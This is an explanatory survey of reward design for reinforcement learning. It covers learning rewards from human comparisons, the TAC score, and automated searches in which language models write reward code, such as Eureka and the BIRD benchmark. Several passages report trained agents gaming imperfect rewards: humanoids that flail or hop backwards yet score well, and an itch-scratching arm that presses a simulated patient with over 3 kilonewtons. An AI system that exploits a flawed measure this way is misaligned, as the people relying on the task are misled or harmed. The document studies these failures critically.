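*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) points out that demonstrating a task is harder for a person than judging the result. Most people can tell whether a robot has done a somersault well, but few could control the robot well enough to make it do one.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore asked people to compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns the total predicted reward of each clip, R₁ and R₂, into the probability that a person prefers the first:

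P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability that the person chooses the first clip is 0.73. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second, so a wrong prediction leads to a larger correction. The agent then learns from the model's rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning.

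Agents trained this way learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the written reward, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' experience. Christiano and colleagues also trained complex new behaviours with about an hour of human time. That compares well with the 70-odd training runs in Khandelwal and Gupta's log, although the tasks were different and neither figure includes all the engineers' work. Developers later used the same approach to train reward models for language models.

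A person can compare only what the agent has done, so comparisons may be of little use early in a hard task. The Atari paper combines comparisons with demonstrations. The agent first imitates the demonstrations, then improves with the help of a reward model trained on both. This worked in games that require a lot of exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge. The combined method takes more of a person's time, but the demonstrations give the agent a starting point from which comparisons are informative.

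### A score for a reward that a person has written

Some engineers want to keep writing rewards themselves because they can read and correct them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a way to check such a reward before training anything. A person who knows the task ranks some trajectories, the engineer calculates each one's return under the reward, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures how well the two rankings agree:

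TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. This is the Kendall rank correlation that Booth and colleagues used, with its correction for ties written out.

In one example, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A car that crashes on 10% of its trips has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, more than it gets for staying parked. Most people would rather it stayed parked. The ranking by return and the ranking by human preference agree on five of the six pairs of these four options, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The disagreement can be found by arithmetic, without training an agent. Knox and colleagues found this kind of fault throughout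 their driving audit.

Muslimani and colleagues then asked 11 practitioners to choose one reward from each pair for Hungry-Thirsty, the grid for which experts had written many invalid rewards. The participants also saw 12 trajectories in order of quality.

| Information about the two rewards | Choices of the better reward | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| The rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| TAC as well | 93% | 1.96 |
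| TAC and a plot of the two rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

TAC also roughly halved the average time, though the difference was not statistically significant. This time excludes ranking the trajectories, which the researchers did automatically from the task metric. The choices were also fairly clear-cut. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained with the worse reward ended up fed for fewer than two steps per episode on average, compared with about 30 to 52 for the better one. The study shows that TAC helps people spot a very bad reward.

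### Eleven attempts to land a spacecraft

In the follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the weights themselves. The task was Lunar Lander, a standard test in which a spacecraft must land between two flags, and the reward had eight terms. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and each practitioner saw 15 of these pairs. All the practitioners could see the return that their current weights gave each clip, and six of them also saw TAC.

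After the session, the researchers trained agents with each participant's final reward and measured how often they touched down on the landing pad:

| Feedback | TAC of final reward | Landings on the pad | Rounds of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns only | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| Returns only | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| Returns only | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| Returns only | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| Returns only | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
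| Returns and TAC | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| Returns and TAC | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| Returns and TAC | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| Returns and TAC | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| Returns and TAC | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| Returns and TAC | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |

The average success rate was 63% with TAC and 20% without it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the groups had only five and six people, so one or two different participants could have changed that. People with TAC also rated the workload about 30% lower. TAC hardly reduced tuning, which took 44 rounds on average with it and 50 without it.

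The table also shows that TAC is a rough guide to how well an agent will do. Rewards with scores of 0.61 and 0.62 led to success rates of 0% and 100%, respectively. One participant removed every hint and left only a reward of 1,000 for a safe landing. This reward's score of 0.73 was among the highest, but agents trained on it landed on the pad only 17% of the time. The reward was sparse, and it was the same whether the agent landed safely on the pad or away from it.

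TAC can't detect the first of these problems because it measures only whether the reward ranks behaviour correctly. Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves TAC unchanged if all the trajectories start in the same way. This invariance is useful for checking whether a reward describes the task. But in the corridor, the sparse reward would get the same score with or without an ideal potential, even though a learner finds the goal much sooner with one.

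### Letting the comparisons set the weights

Since tuning was still slow with TAC, Muslimani and colleagues also tried to learn the weights directly from the comparisons. TAC moves in jumps as pairs change order, so small adjustments to the weights often have no effect on it. They replaced it with a smooth approximation, Soft-TAC, whose loss for each comparison is

1 − tanh(return of the preferred clip − return of the other clip)

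The loss is close to 0 when the model's returns strongly favor the option the person chose, and close to 2 when they strongly favor the other option. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a comparison that the model gets badly wrong has little influence on training. If the model gives the rejected option a return that is higher by 5, the slope is about 0.0002, compared with 0.99 for the usual cross-entropy loss. This limits the harm from careless answers, but it can also keep the model from learning from a correct answer that would fix a serious error.

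With the 148 comparisons from Lunar Lander, agents trained on rewards learned with Soft-TAC landed on the pad 70% of the time. The cross-entropy loss gave 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The learned rewards did about as well as those that practitioners had tuned with TAC, and significantly better than those tuned without it. Tuning with TAC also required an expert's comparisons, plus an average of 44 rounds of tuning, so learning the weights takes much less human time once the comparisons exist.

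The method can also produce different behaviour from the same reward terms. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the researchers ranked 79 drives from aggressive to timid and used 118 comparisons to learn two weights for each style. The aggressive style had a weight of 2.7 for overtaking and almost no penalty for collisions, while the timid style had no reward for overtaking and a collision penalty of 2.4. The recorded drives came from 19 cars, but the agents drove all 552 cars in the game on the same track. The aggressive agents overtook and collided more than the timid ones, so the learned weights carried over to other cars.

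In both of these tasks, engineers had already written the reward terms, and only the weights were missing. Learning a whole reward from the robot's raw state and actions was harder. For two simulated robots, Hopper and Reacher, six or seven people each rated roughly 110 to 160 clips. A program converted each person's ratings into thousands of comparisons, which saved them time.

| Training reward | Hopper: return under the reference reward | Reacher: return under the reference reward |
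|---|---|---|
| Learned with cross-entropy | 991 | −30.6 |
| Learned with Soft-TAC | 1,011 | −23.3 |
| Reference reward | 2,540 | −3.5 |

The evaluation favours the reference rewards, because they also served as the measure of success, but the gap is large. In Lunar Lander too, agents trained with the environment's own reward landed on the pad every time. Comparisons saved the practitioners much of the tuning, but none of the learned rewards in these three tasks matched an engineer's finished reward.

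## How do programs search for reward functions?

Every method for inferring a reward relies on people to judge, demonstrate or correct. When a computer can measure the task metric by itself, it can take over the trial and error as well. Nearly all programs that do this repeat four steps:

1. Propose one or more reward functions.
2. Train an agent with each of them.
3. Score each trained agent on the task metric.
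4. Use the scores to propose better reward functions, and start again.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one real round of such a search, in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for teaching a simulated robot arm to press a button. All eight passed the code checks, and each was used to train an agent for a million steps. The best reward function led to a success rate of 89%, and the worst led to 0%.

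### What a search costs

The cost is the number of candidates times the cost of one training run. Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk in 15 minutes on one graphics card, which gives these budgets:

| Search | Training runs | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| Five rounds of 16 candidates | 80 | 20 hours |
| The same search from five fresh starts | 400 | 100 hours |
| The same, with five agents per candidate | 2,000 | 500 hours |

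Training only one agent per candidate reward saves computation, but the search then tends to pick rewards whose training runs were lucky. Suppose that 16 rewards are equally good, with an average success rate of 50%, and that luck changes each run's score with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the luck is normally distributed, the best of the 16 scores will be about 68% on average. The search would then overestimate the winner by about 18 points and base the next round of candidates on it.

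A program can also reject bad candidate rewards before training. *A Bird's-Eye View* describes a method called CARD, which keeps recordings from earlier rounds and checks whether a new reward ranks the successful ones above the failures. The check takes almost no computation, but like Muslimani and colleagues' alignment coefficient, it can't detect a reward that is too sparse to learn from.

Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 rewards for the Boxes environment because they searched a fixed grid of values. Later methods use the results from one candidate to choose the next.

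### Evolving a formula

Genetic programming treats each reward function as a small program. It starts with a population of random programs, scores them all, and makes the next generation by altering or combining copies of the better ones. One program might return a reward of 1 when the agent has just eaten and −0.05 otherwise. An altered copy might replace −0.05 with −0.1, or test for thirst instead of hunger.

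Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, evolved reward functions for the Hungry-Thirsty grid. An evolved reward based only on the agent's hunger and thirst outperformed the best reward from Singh and colleagues' search, which used the same two inputs. Their search was limited to a fixed list of values, while evolution could also produce values in between.

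Niekum then added the agent's two coordinates as inputs. With more possible programs to search, evolution lagged until about the tenth generation, but it ended with a slightly better reward. The coordinates may have helped because food and water are always in corners, even though their locations can vary between lifetimes. In two further tests, he added two or four random numbers as inputs, and progress slowed relatively little.

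So the designer can offer more inputs than the reward needs and let the search select the useful ones. Niekum calls the results early, and the grid was tiny. Each generation also requires a full set of new lifetimes, which would take a long time for a robot with dozens of joints.

### Following the slope

Evolutionary search only compares the scores of different reward functions. A gradient method also calculates whether to raise or lower each number in a reward function, and it can do this from a single agent's lifetime.

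Suppose that the agent in one cell of the corridor chooses between left and right at random, with better odds for the action that has the higher value estimate:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q(right) − Q(left))))

Both estimates start at 0, so the probability of going right is 0.5. The agent goes right once and receives a reward ρ. With a learning rate of 0.5, and ignoring later rewards, Q(right) becomes 0.5ρ. The probability of going right next time is then 1/(1 + exp(−0.5ρ)), and its slope at ρ = 0 is 0.125. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.1 would raise the probability from 0.5 to about 0.5125. If going right improves the task metric, the program should increase ρ. It can calculate this from the slope without training a second agent.

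A real lifetime contains thousands of such updates, and each depends on the ones before it. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, used the chain rule to work backwards through all of them. They started from random rewards in three grids. In a grid with a fixed goal, 25 rounds were enough to match shaping with the optimal value function as the potential. Unlike that potential, the gradient method didn't require anyone to solve the task first.

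In Hungry-Thirsty, the search took over 100 rounds but finished in minutes, while exhaustive search and genetic methods took hours. Its reward was slightly worse than both the one from exhaustive search and a simple reward of 1 for eating and −0.1 otherwise, which a person could quickly write by hand. The method also gets stuck if the agent never eats, because a lifetime that scores 0 gives no gradient to follow. When this happened, Dabney and Barto had to move the reward a small step in a partly random direction.

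Sorg, Lewis and Singh's online method also follows a gradient, but it is designed for agents that plan. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) applied the idea to agents that learn a policy, using a single task and a single lifetime.

### Does a learned reward transfer?

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) extended this to many lifetimes. Each lifetime begins with a new, randomly initialised agent and a task drawn from some range. Only the reward function carries over to the next lifetime, and the search adjusts it to maximise the total true reward over a lifetime.

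The reward function is a recurrent neural network, which has a memory. Its input is everything that has happened to the agent so far, including in earlier episodes. In a grid called Empty Rooms, an invisible goal stays in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. A useful reward has to encourage the agent to visit new places until it finds the goal, and to go to the goal from then on. The corridor's bonus for time since the last visit could only encourage exploration, whereas a reward with a memory can stop rewarding exploration once the agent has found the goal.

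Working backwards through an agent's whole lifetime would have taken too much computation, so Zheng and colleagues went back through a limited number of policy updates and trained a second network to estimate how much true reward the rest of the lifetime would bring.

Zheng and colleagues report that the learned rewards captured knowledge about both exploring and using what the agent had found. The rewards still worked when the researchers changed the environment's dynamics, the agent's interface with it or the agent's learning algorithm, while policies carried over from earlier lifetimes did not generalise well. Their explanation, which matches Sutton and Barto's old maxim, is that a reward captures "what" to strive for and a policy captures "how" to behave. They add that knowledge in a reward takes longer to have an effect, because each new agent still has to learn from it.

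This seems to contradict the findings of Booth and colleagues, whose rewards often failed with a new algorithm. The difference may be that Zheng and colleagues optimised their reward over many different untrained agents, and that their reward takes the agent's history as input, so it can respond to how a particular agent is learning, which a list of four numbers can't do. But the experiments used small grids designed for the purpose, so they show that a search can find a reward that transfers, but not how often it would find one for a robot.

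### Tuning the weights of a template

Engineers who want a reward they can read may prefer to write the terms themselves and let a program find the weights. *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018) describes how AutoRL does this for robot navigation. AutoRL trains an agent with each set of weights, scores it on the true objective and keeps the best. The first batch of trials uses random weights between 0 and 1. After that, an optimiser chooses each new set based on all the completed trials.

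It then keeps that reward fixed and searches for the best size of neural network. The search is split into two phases because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of settings. If five weights and five network settings can each take five values, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 10 million. Searching the weights first and the network second leaves 2 × 5⁵ = 6,250. But this can miss the best combination, because the best weights may depend on the network, much as Dierkes and colleagues found that they depend on the algorithm's settings.

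Training 1,000 navigation agents took 12 days, an average of one every 17 minutes. This was possible only because many of them trained at the same time.

*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested AutoRL on four simulated robot tasks with two learning algorithms. AutoRL beat both hand-tuned rewards and a search over the algorithm's settings, and it often found better policies sooner than the settings search. The advantage was greatest for complex robots such as the humanoid. AutoRL also did as well or better when the true objective was simpler, which reduces the work of writing a good metric.

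The template limits which reward functions the search can find. If an engineer forgets to include a term for passenger comfort, no choice of weights will make up for it.

### Language models fill in the template

Large language models changed the first step of the loop, because they can propose a reward from a description of the task. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) kept the template but had OpenAI's GPT-4 set its values. The model turns a request such as "do a moonwalk" into a structured description of the motion by completing sentences with choices and numbers. It then translates the description into code that sets the targets and weights of hand-written reward terms.

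The system uses a planner instead of training a policy. At every step, the planner uses the reward and a simulator to recalculate the best next movements. Users can therefore see the result at once and ask for changes in ordinary words. The system reliably solved 90% of 17 tasks for a four-legged robot and a robot hand, compared with 50% for a system in which the language model combined ready-made skills.

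This nearly eliminates the time spent on the inner search. But planning in real time requires a simulator that is fast and accurate enough, and someone had to write the reward terms and a motion template for each kind of robot.

### Eureka step by step

Eureka, by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, did away with the template. GPT-4 wrote the whole reward function as a Python program, and a search improved it. The search works like this:

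1. **The prompt.** The model receives a short task description, such as "to make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the program can observe. A script leaves out the existing reward. General tips tell the model to return each reward component separately as well as the total.
2. **The first batch.** The model writes 16 reward functions independently. Some contain bugs, but a whole batch rarely fails. If 70% of programs crashed, all 16 would crash about once in 300 batches. In every environment tested, at least one of the first 16 ran.
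3. **Training and selection.** Each working reward trains one agent with PPO. The program measures the task metric and selects the reward with the highest score.
4. **Reflection.** The program reports how each component of the winning reward changed during training, along with the task metric and the length of episodes. The prompt adds advice for reading these numbers. If the success rate stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole reward. If a component hardly changes, the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is much larger than the others, the model should rescale it.
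5. **Revision.** The model writes 16 new versions of the winner. It sees only the latest winner and its statistics, without the earlier history.

A search has five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of up to 400 training runs. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics cards.

In one search for a running humanoid, the best reward function in the second round was exp(speed) + exp(height of the torso). During training, the speed component rose from 1 to 204 while the height component stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 concluded from these statistics that the height component had little effect. It changed the formula to exp(speed/5) + exp(height/10) and added a penalty for using energy. At a speed of 5.3, dividing by 5 reduces the first term from 200 to 2.9, so it is no longer much larger than the others. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

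The model could have learned from a task score alone that the reward was mediocre, but not which part to fix. When Ma and colleagues removed the component statistics, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

The explanations that come with the code are less reliable than the scores. In another example, a robot hand had to turn an object to a given orientation. GPT-4 decided to add a penalty for spinning the object faster than 5 units, and wrote

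penalty = exp(−10 × (speed − 5)) for speeds above 5

This is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and 0.00005 at a speed of 6. The "penalty for large angular velocities" is therefore largest just over the limit and nearly vanishes at higher speeds. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. The increase may have been luck, since each score came from a single training run, or the penalty may have helped for some other reason. The search selects code that scores well, whether or not the code matches its description.

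### What Eureka achieved

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, and compared its rewards with the reference rewards. They report in their summary that Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of the tasks, but that figure includes ties. Eureka matched or exceeded the reference reward on 24 of the 29 tasks, with all nine in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other. The average improvement was 52%, on a scale where 0 is the result of training on the task metric itself and 1 is the result of training on the reference reward. They capped each task's score at 3 so that a few extreme successes wouldn't dominate the average.

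The comparison between Eureka and the human-designed reference rewards was biased in both directions. It used algorithm settings that others had tuned for the reference rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka could select the best of up to 400 candidates by the same metric used in the final comparison, and nobody knows how many versions the human designers had tried.

The search improved on GPT-4's first attempts, which were worse on average than the reference rewards. Two rounds of 16 attempts each gave better results than 32 first attempts. Eureka could also start from a human reward. In a task where two robot hands pour water from a kettle, the human reward led to a success rate of 11%, and one round of revision raised this to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing which quantities matter but less good at combining them. This fits what Booth and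 colleagues saw in their 30 experts.

In the most striking result, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen between its fingers. It first practised turning the pen to random positions, then trained on the spinning sequence with the same reward. Without the practice stage, even a good reward was not enough for the hand to complete a single spin.

### A person in the loop, or a robot

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), published a month before Eureka, also had GPT-4 write free-form reward code, but used a person's feedback instead of a metric. After training, a user watches a video of the agent and comments on it. In one case, the instruction for a four-legged robot to lie down left unclear which way up it should be, so the user explained and the model revised the code. The method needs only a few training runs because the user can say directly what is wrong.

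Without comments, the rewards did about as well as expert-written ones or better on 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks. On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the prompt included an expert's reward for a similar task. Without that example, the first attempt was worse and comments helped less. The researchers gave the comments themselves, so it is unclear how well an ordinary user would do.

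*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) searched for rewards that would also work on real robots. An agent can often score higher in a simulator by straining its motors or moving unnaturally, so a search that selects for simulated scores tends to favour rewards without safety terms. *DrEureka* therefore told the language model to include terms for smooth and stable movement. It also had the model choose how to vary the simulator's physics during training, such as the floor's friction, so that the robot wouldn't depend on one exact value. To find sensible limits, the program first varied each quantity separately and checked how far it could change before the trained robot failed.

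A real four-legged robot then had to walk at 2 m/s:

| Reward and physics | Average speed in m/s |
|---|---|
| Human design for both | 1.32 |
| Eureka, fixed physics | 0 |
| DrEureka reward, fixed physics | 1.21 |
| DrEureka reward and varied physics, average of 16 versions | 1.66 |
| DrEureka reward and varied physics, best of 16 versions | 1.83 |

The safety instructions seem to have made the largest difference, because the robot walked at 1.21 m/s with the new reward even when the policy was trained with fixed physics. The average of the 16 policies is the fairer comparison with the human design, since finding the best one required testing all 16 on the robot. The human-designed policy had also been trained for a range of speeds, not only for 2 m/s. The method was also tried on walking on a yoga ball, a task with no human design to copy. In the laboratory, the robot stayed on the ball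 for 15 seconds on average, with a loose strap to catch it if it fell.

### What a person still has to supply

| Method | What the program searches | What judges a candidate | What a person supplies besides the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niekum | Formulas | Task metric | Metric, list of inputs |
| Zheng and colleagues | Values in a neural network | True reward over a lifetime | True reward, range of tasks |
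| AutoRL | Weights | Task metric | Metric, reward terms |
| Language to Rewards | Weights and targets | User | Task description, reward terms, motion template |
| Text2Reward | Code | User | Task description, outline of the environment, comments |
| Eureka | Code | Task metric | Task description, metric |
| DrEureka | Code and physics ranges | Task metric, then a real robot | Task description, metric, safety instructions |

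All of these programs need a simulator, because training hundreds of agents from scratch would wear out a real robot. Those that use a language model also need a task description, and people make mistakes in these too. In one of the benchmark descriptions that Eureka used, for a task named DoorCloseInward, the goal is for "a closed door to be opened". But by the task's metric, the agent succeeds when the door handles are close together, as they are when the door is shut. A search can recover from a wrong description if some candidate happens to satisfy the metric.

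An automatic search can't recover from a wrong metric in the same way, because only the metric decides which reward is better. Eureka's metric for the running humanoid measured only forward speed. Ma and colleagues therefore ran a version in which a person commented in plain words on what was wrong with the gait, and then showed 20 people videos of both runners. A large majority preferred the one trained with the comments, although it ran a bit slower and so would have scored lower on the metric.

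## How good are the rewards that language models write?

The published scores for Eureka, Text2Reward and similar programs don't show which is best, because the programs were tested on different tasks, with different language models and different amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduced BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such programs under equal conditions.

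BIRD describes each method as a list of settings, such as how many rewards to write per round, what feedback to give the language model and how to pick a winner. Methods that share a setting run the same code, so accidental differences in programming can't decide the result. BIRD includes 14 published methods, and the researchers compared six of them:

| Method | How it searches | How it picks the best reward |
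|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the winner of each round | Score |
| R* | Also swaps terms between saved rewards and refits their numbers | Score |
| REvolve | Evolves several separate populations of rewards | Score |
| RF-Agent | Explores a tree of earlier rewards | Score |
| CARD | Writes one reward per round and checks it against old recordings | No ranking |
| Reward Design Agent (RDA) | Revises the winner of each round | A model that watches the agent |

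Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote all the rewards. Each search had five rounds of eight rewards and trained one agent per reward, 40 in total, while CARD trained only four. The 21 tasks came from four suites: ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, five with simple simulated bodies from MuJoCo, four from Assistax, in which a robot arm cares for a patient, and two from HumanoidBench, walking and crawling.

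REvolve did best on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. None of the other methods was consistently and clearly better than another. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than you would expect with a tenth of the training budget.

On three of the four suites, the methods that rank by score still relied on a human-written reward. They chose among the language model's attempts by their return under the benchmark's reference reward, although the model never saw that reward. The comparison also included no agents trained on the reference rewards themselves, so it shows which search method works better, but not whether any of them produces better rewards than an expert.

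### Why more rounds bring less

Scores rose less with each round. The researchers say this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights without changing the structure.

They also used EPIC distance, which ignores potential-based shaping, to measure how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward. The distance is 0 for two rewards with the same optimal policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On Meta-World, it was already about 0.2 to 0.3 in the first round and rose slightly over five rounds. Across 40 combinations of method and task, it rose significantly in ten and fell significantly in one.

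Distance from the reference reward also had almost no correlation with the score (−0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on MuJoCo). So the searches improved the agents without rediscovering the experts' rewards. Singh and colleagues similarly found in Boxes that the best reward for a learner was not the obvious one.

With 16 training runs, a designer can test 16 first attempts at a reward or make 16 successive revisions of one reward. With Eureka on Meta-World, the choice made no visible difference on seven of the ten tasks. On the other three, which all had room for improvement, a single round of 16 first attempts did worst. Feedback therefore helps when the first attempts can still be improved.

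### Thirty ideas, four that clearly helped

The researchers then switched 30 design choices on, one at a time, in Eureka, RDA and CARD. They tested each on nine tasks with five runs per task. Only four clearly helped:

- **Best checkpoint:** Keep the version of the agent from the moment in training when its return was highest, not the last version.
- **Summarised feedback:** Give the language model a summary of the results.
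- **Task success:** Rank the rewards by how often the agent succeeds.
- **Longer memory:** Show the language model the last four turns of the search.

Even this may be a slight overestimate. If none of the 30 choices had any effect, about one would still look helpful by chance with 95% confidence intervals.

In BIRD's tests, statistics on each component of the reward brought no clear benefit, although they had helped in Eureka's original tests. The two results come from different tasks and language models. Claude Opus 5 may need such statistics less than GPT-4 did, but BIRD did not vary the model, so its results don't show whether this is true. Tips on reward engineering and access to the environment's source code also brought no clear benefit.

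Next, they looked for a better combination. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks, changing one choice or one group of related choices at a time. The last configuration beat RDA's success rate on these tasks by 21 percentage points, and they named it ERA-U. It adds five things to RDA:

- The language model describes its plan before it writes the code.
- The search keeps the best checkpoint of each agent.
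- The model that watches the agent gives a finer-grained score.
- That model also sees the robot's measured states.
- A new reward replaces the old one only if it scores higher.

Changing one setting, so that the reference reward ranks the candidates, turns ERA-U into ERA-S.

ERA-S and ERA-U came first and second in the overall ranking. They kept those places when the researchers left out every task used during development, so their success probably isn't limited to those tasks. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, but ERA-U's lead over REvolve is doubtful, because elsewhere the researchers leave REvolve out of the methods they say ERA-U beats. Of the 20 tasks that separated the methods, ERA-S had the highest average on nine and older methods on seven.

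Some of the gain may come from how the agents are selected and trained rather than from better rewards. Choosing the best checkpoint improves the agent without changing the reward. RDA and both ERA methods also start each new agent from the best earlier one, so an agent in the fifth round can have had five rounds of training, while Eureka's agents are trained from scratch. But starting from an earlier agent brought no clear benefit when the researchers tested it separately.

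### Does a high score mean the intended behaviour?

Two of BIRD's authors watched 257 clips of trained agents without knowing which method had produced them. They rated how fully the agent had completed the task and how natural its behaviour was, meaning how close it came to what they would expect. Here are the completion ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Suite | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
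|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The last two correlations are low for opposite reasons. In Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark and probably wrong, because they could see the arm reach the patient but often couldn't see whether the tool touched the right place. In HumanoidBench, the benchmark's metric was too lenient, because it rewards an upright body that moves forward even if nobody would call the movement walking.

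Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward's success threshold, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed their limbs. To rule out training as the cause, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies, so the problem is in the reference reward.

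An Assistax policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. That would cause a real patient severe pain.

The study is very small, and both raters were authors who knew its purpose. Their ratings agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83 across the 24 clips both rated) but less on naturalness (0.54 across 17 clips). For Assistax, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.76. "Natural" is also a debatable standard, since a designer who wants only speed may not care how a robot runs. But some failures are clear even in a small sample, such as a robot hopping backwards instead of walking as intended, or a force of 3 kilonewtons, which is too much for an arm.

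### Judging the video as well as the score

If a score can hide such behaviour, a program could look at the behaviour itself. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Their method, RDA, works like this:

1. The model splits the instruction into subtasks. For "push the package to the goal", these include walking to the package, getting behind it and placing both hands on it.
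2. It writes several reward functions, with components that match the subtasks.
3. An agent trains on each reward, and the program records three attempts by each agent.
4. The model looks at 20 images from each attempt, together with the values of the reward components. It gives each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains why.
5. The reward with the best average goes forward. The model may reword one subtask, and it revises the code to fix the main failure.

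In one search, a humanoid robot pushed the package by leaning on it with its chest. The language model scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and wrote that the contact was weak. It then multiplied the reward for pushing by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so the robot earns nothing for pushing unless both hands touch the package. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right hand 0, multiplying by the average would still give the robot 40% of the reward. A success rate can't reveal this problem, because the package reaches the goal either way.

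Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill suite and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. They measured the success rate and an "alignment rate". For the alignment rate, another vision-language model rated how well videos followed the instruction.

| Reward | Tabletop: alignment | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
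| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human-written, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Human-written, sparse | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Both searches beat the human-written rewards by a wide margin. As in Eureka's original tests, the searches could keep the best of many candidates (20 or 40 here), while nobody retuned the experts' rewards for this learner. The result still shows that a designer who uses a reference reward without retuning it can do much worse than a search.

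The comparison between RDA and Eureka is harder to interpret. On the humanoid tasks, each did better on the measure closest to the one it used in its search. RDA picks rewards by judging videos and led on alignment, while Eureka picks them by score and led on success. GPT-5 guided RDA's search, and to reduce bias, Lee and colleagues had a different model, GPT-4.1, rate alignment. But both models come from OpenAI, and GPT-4.1 may well overlook the same faults as GPT-5.

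The basketball task suggests that this is a real problem. GPT-4.1 gave RDA's agents an alignment rate of 1.00, which is reserved for achieving every goal as intended, but their success rate was 0. Lee and colleagues observed that the reward for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it. Eureka's agents succeeded a third of the time but got an alignment rate of 0.50. Without this task, RDA's lead in alignment on the humanoid tasks shrinks from 0.23 to about 0.14.

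The package task is better evidence for RDA, because both methods nearly always delivered the package but did so in different ways. Eureka's robot threw the package and had an alignment rate of 0.29, while RDA's pushed it and had a rate of 0.67. On this task and one with a charger, adding video analysis to Eureka's loop raised average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Video analysis therefore seems to help, though the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

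In BIRD, though, Claude Opus 5 rated high-scoring agents less accurately than people did. Its completion ratings for these agents differed from the benchmark scores by 0.42 on average, while people's ratings differed by about 0.23. A search that relies on such model ratings therefore gets less useful guidance as its agents improve. BIRD recommends giving the model any quantity that it can't see, such as speed or contact force.

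### A racing car without a metric

The agent GT Sophy has reached champion level in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Reinforcement-learning experts and game designers at Sony AI wrote its reward function by hand, with rewards for progress round the track and penalties for collisions, cutting corners and unsporting driving. According to GTPlanet's *ChatGPT Could Teach the Next Gran Turismo Sophy How to Race* (2026), this took "countless hours".

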